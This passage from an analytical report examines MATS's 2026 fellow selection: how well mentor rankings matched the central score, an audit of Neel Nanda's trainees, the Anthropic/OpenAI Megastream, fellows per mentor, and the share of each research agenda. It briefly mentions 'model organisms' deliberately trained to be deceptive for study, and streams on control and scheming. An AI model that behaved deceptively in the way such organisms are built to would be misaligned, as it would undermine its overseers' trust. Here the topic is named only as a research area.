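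Mentors seem to have used their freedom to rank candidates differently from the central score. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares that score with the order in which 25 streams ranked their candidates. A correlation of 1 means a stream's order matched the score exactly, and −1 means it was exactly reversed. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of +0.20. Most streams ranked fewer than ten people, so chance explains some of the spread. The central screen had also removed most of the low scorers, which makes any agreement harder to see. Even so, few mentors can have been copying the central order.

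Central screening can still affect the mix of agendas by changing how many suitable applicants reach each stream. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* examines which qualities predicted whether each group of streams would rank an applicant. Mathematics mattered most for interpretability streams. An applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being ranked, other scores being equal. Software engineering and soft skills mattered more for control and oversight streams.

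Mathematics made up only 7% of the central score, so an applicant with excellent mathematics and average engineering might have appealed to an interpretability mentor but never reached one. This could have reduced the number of interpretability fellows, but only if mentors then ran short of people they wanted, and there is no sign that they did. The eight interpretability streams ranked 41 people, about five each, which is close to the figures for evaluations and control.

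MATS also let some applicants past the screen for other reasons. It advanced 14 because of their results on a standard coding test, and streams ranked five of them. It advanced another 133 because a language model had recommended them for particular streams, and streams ranked 22 of those. These exceptions took some account of individual streams' needs, which a single score could not do.

### How many fellows got their first choice

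MATS reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 18 joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted a list. Excluding those 18, 44% got their first choice.

These figures exclude applicants who received no offer. Applicants could also choose only among existing streams, so even a figure of 100% would not have shown that they determined the mix of agendas.

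Applicants spread fairly evenly across the main empirical agendas. At least 604 applied to an interpretability stream, 627 to one in control or oversight and 699 to one in evaluations. Applicants could choose as many streams as they liked, so these counts are weak evidence of what they wanted most. But the counts don't support the idea that interpretability was still far more popular than everything else.

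### The audit of Nanda's trainees

Nanda kept his separate admissions process and planned for the same numbers as in winter 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives 2 February as the start date of the online training. Applications for the other streams closed on 18 January, so trainees who wanted another option had to apply through the main process before the training started.

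Twenty-three of them did. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares their results with those of other applicants:

| Group | People | Ranked by a stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees who passed the central screen | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Trainees who failed it | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| All applicants in the empirical group who reached the streams | 791 | 147 | 19% |
| Applicants in the same group who failed and had no other route | 892 | 0 | 0% |

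Trainees who failed the screen did as well as those who passed it, and much better than the typical applicant who reached the streams. But with only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 79%. The trainees were also an unusual group, because Nanda had already chosen them based on a long research task.

The bigger difficulty is that the audit leaves open who ranked the eight. It suggests that the rankings may have come from Nanda's own process. MATS's summary, *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, attributes them "mostly" to that process but adds no evidence. Conmy, who interviews trainees Nanda turns down, could also have ranked them.

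If Nanda ranked all eight, the audit mainly shows that the central screen selected for different qualities than he did, as one would expect. If other mentors ranked some of them, the case against the screen is stronger, because people with no stake in Nanda's method also wanted applicants whom MATS had filtered out. Mentors ranked 13 trainees across both groups. If Nanda ranked only the eight he planned to take, other mentors must have ranked at least five, though not necessarily any of those who had failed. But he may also have ranked some people as reserves.

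Timing may explain the disagreement more simply. The screen used applications written before the training, while the stream mentors could probably see the trainees' work during it. Five weeks of observed work should be a better guide than a form, so a mentor who used it would sometimes disagree with the screen even if the form had been scored perfectly.

According to the audit, the 14 trainees who failed the screen were clearly below the bar. Yet their average score was 2.12, higher than the 0.06 average of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the normal way. Either the screen used something besides this score, or the data contain an error. The audit is a reason for MATS to check whether its screen misses good researchers, but it is too small and unclear to show that the screen does.

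### The Megastream

Nanda ran the largest known stream under one mentor, while researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI combined their streams into the Megastream. In summer 2026 it had 13 named mentors, 11 from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, according to MATS. At the start of the programme, dozens of researchers from these companies, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects to the fellows.

The subjects extended to the welfare of AI models and defences against misuse. Researchers also built "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a fault such as deceptiveness so that others can study it. One of the mentors, Sara Price, had been a MATS fellow in 2024, so fellows were no longer becoming mentors only in the interpretability streams, where this was most visible.

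The Megastream had few fellows. It considered about 600 applicants, 87 of whom completed its five-hour engineering test, and made offers to six of those 87, according to MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. The stream had about 13% of MATS's mentors but made only 5% of its 126 offers. Nanda alone planned to take more than six people. The Megastream's real total may have been higher, because Anthropic was considering some MATS applicants through its own fellowship, and the six offers do not include anyone who came only by that route.

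Because the Megastream had so many mentors for so few fellows, the fellows' preferences could also shape the mix of projects much more than usual. In most streams, a fellow takes a project from one mentor's short list. The Megastream's six fellows would have had dozens of pitches to choose from, even if fellows from other programmes were choosing too.

Eleven of MATS's roughly 100 mentors came from a single stream at Anthropic, and a change in the company's plans could remove them all at once. MATS's *Anthropic* describes the autumn 2026 version with the same 11 Anthropic mentors, but OpenAI's two mentors are already absent from that version. OpenAI opened its own fellowship that September, which may explain why they left.

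The Megastream also included some interpretability. For the summer, MATS gave all 13 mentors the same tags, which included control and red-teaming but not interpretability. For the autumn, it tagged the 11 mentors individually, listing interpretability among the subjects of three (Lindsey, Samuel Marks and Trenton Bricken) and control and monitoring among those of nine. A count based on the summer tags would have missed any interpretability projects those three supervised.

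Other streams ranked roughly 23 (about 29%) of the 80 applicants the Megastream rejected after its test. The test may have helped other mentors find good candidates, much as Nanda's training had done for interpretability, or strong applicants may have applied to several streams.

Google DeepMind and Redwood Research also run group streams. For autumn 2026, MATS says the Google DeepMind stream covers scheming, control, monitoring and tests for loss of control, and expects its mentors to present their projects jointly. Redwood's stream is about control. Together, these employers supply a lot of mentoring outside interpretability, but it comes from many people who each supervise few fellows.

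### Smaller groups

The average number of fellows per mentor has fallen steadily since 2023.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

Part of this fall comes from co-mentoring, since MATS counts everyone on a mentoring team. But the Megastream makes little difference, as the 2026 figure would be 1.3 without its 13 mentors and six offers.

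When most mentors take one or two fellows, an agenda's share of fellows stays close to its share of mentors, so the organisers largely determine the mix of agendas by choosing the mentors. Nanda's stream made up a smaller share of the cohort over time, even as it grew relative to other mentors' groups. His ten fellows in winter 2023-24 were 16% of the cohort. The eight he planned to take in summer 2026 were about 7%, although a group of eight was nearly seven times the average size.

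### The latest agenda mix

MATS has not published what share of fellows worked on each agenda for any 2026 cohort. The closest substitute is the selection analysis, which sorts 34 of the summer streams open to empirical applicants. It leaves out Nanda and three mentors who withdrew, including Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability mentor in winter 2023-24.

| Agenda | Streams | People ranked by at least one of them | Share of all 189 people ranked |
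|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 41 | 22% |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | 11 | 60 | 32% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 59 | 31% |
| Security | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Other empirical work | 1 | 4 | 2% |

The streams add up to 35 because Turner's counts under both interpretability and control. Some people may also appear in more than one row. Adding eight people for Nanda's stream would raise interpretability's share to at most 26%. This is a share of the people whom streams were willing to consider, so the share of fellows could be a few points higher or lower, but a return to the 44% of winter 2023-24 would require a much larger difference. In the two cohorts before 2026 for which figures exist, interpretability accounted for 23% of fellows and then 18% of the people named on posters.

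Governance's share of fellows is harder to estimate, because applicants could choose several tracks. According to MATS, 17 of the people offered places had chosen policy and strategy, and 20 had chosen technical governance. Depending on how many chose both, between 20 and 37 of the 126 offers (16% to 29%) went to people who chose at least one. Some of them may have joined technical streams, so governance's actual share was probably below the top of that range. People who chose policy and strategy were less likely to get an offer (3.8%) than those who chose the empirical track (6.4%).

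For autumn 2026, MATS added a biosecurity track and a founding and field-building track, the latter for people who want to start new organisations or programmes. The empirical track is still the largest, and more than half of the streams MATS lists for it deal mainly with control, monitoring or scheming.

In its call for applications for winter 2027, MATS emphasised the two new tracks and policy and governance. It invited people with backgrounds in national security, US-China relations and nuclear policy. In 2023, MATS had struggled to find anyone to supervise governance research. By late 2026 it was advertising for governance fellows, which suggests it had found mentors for them.
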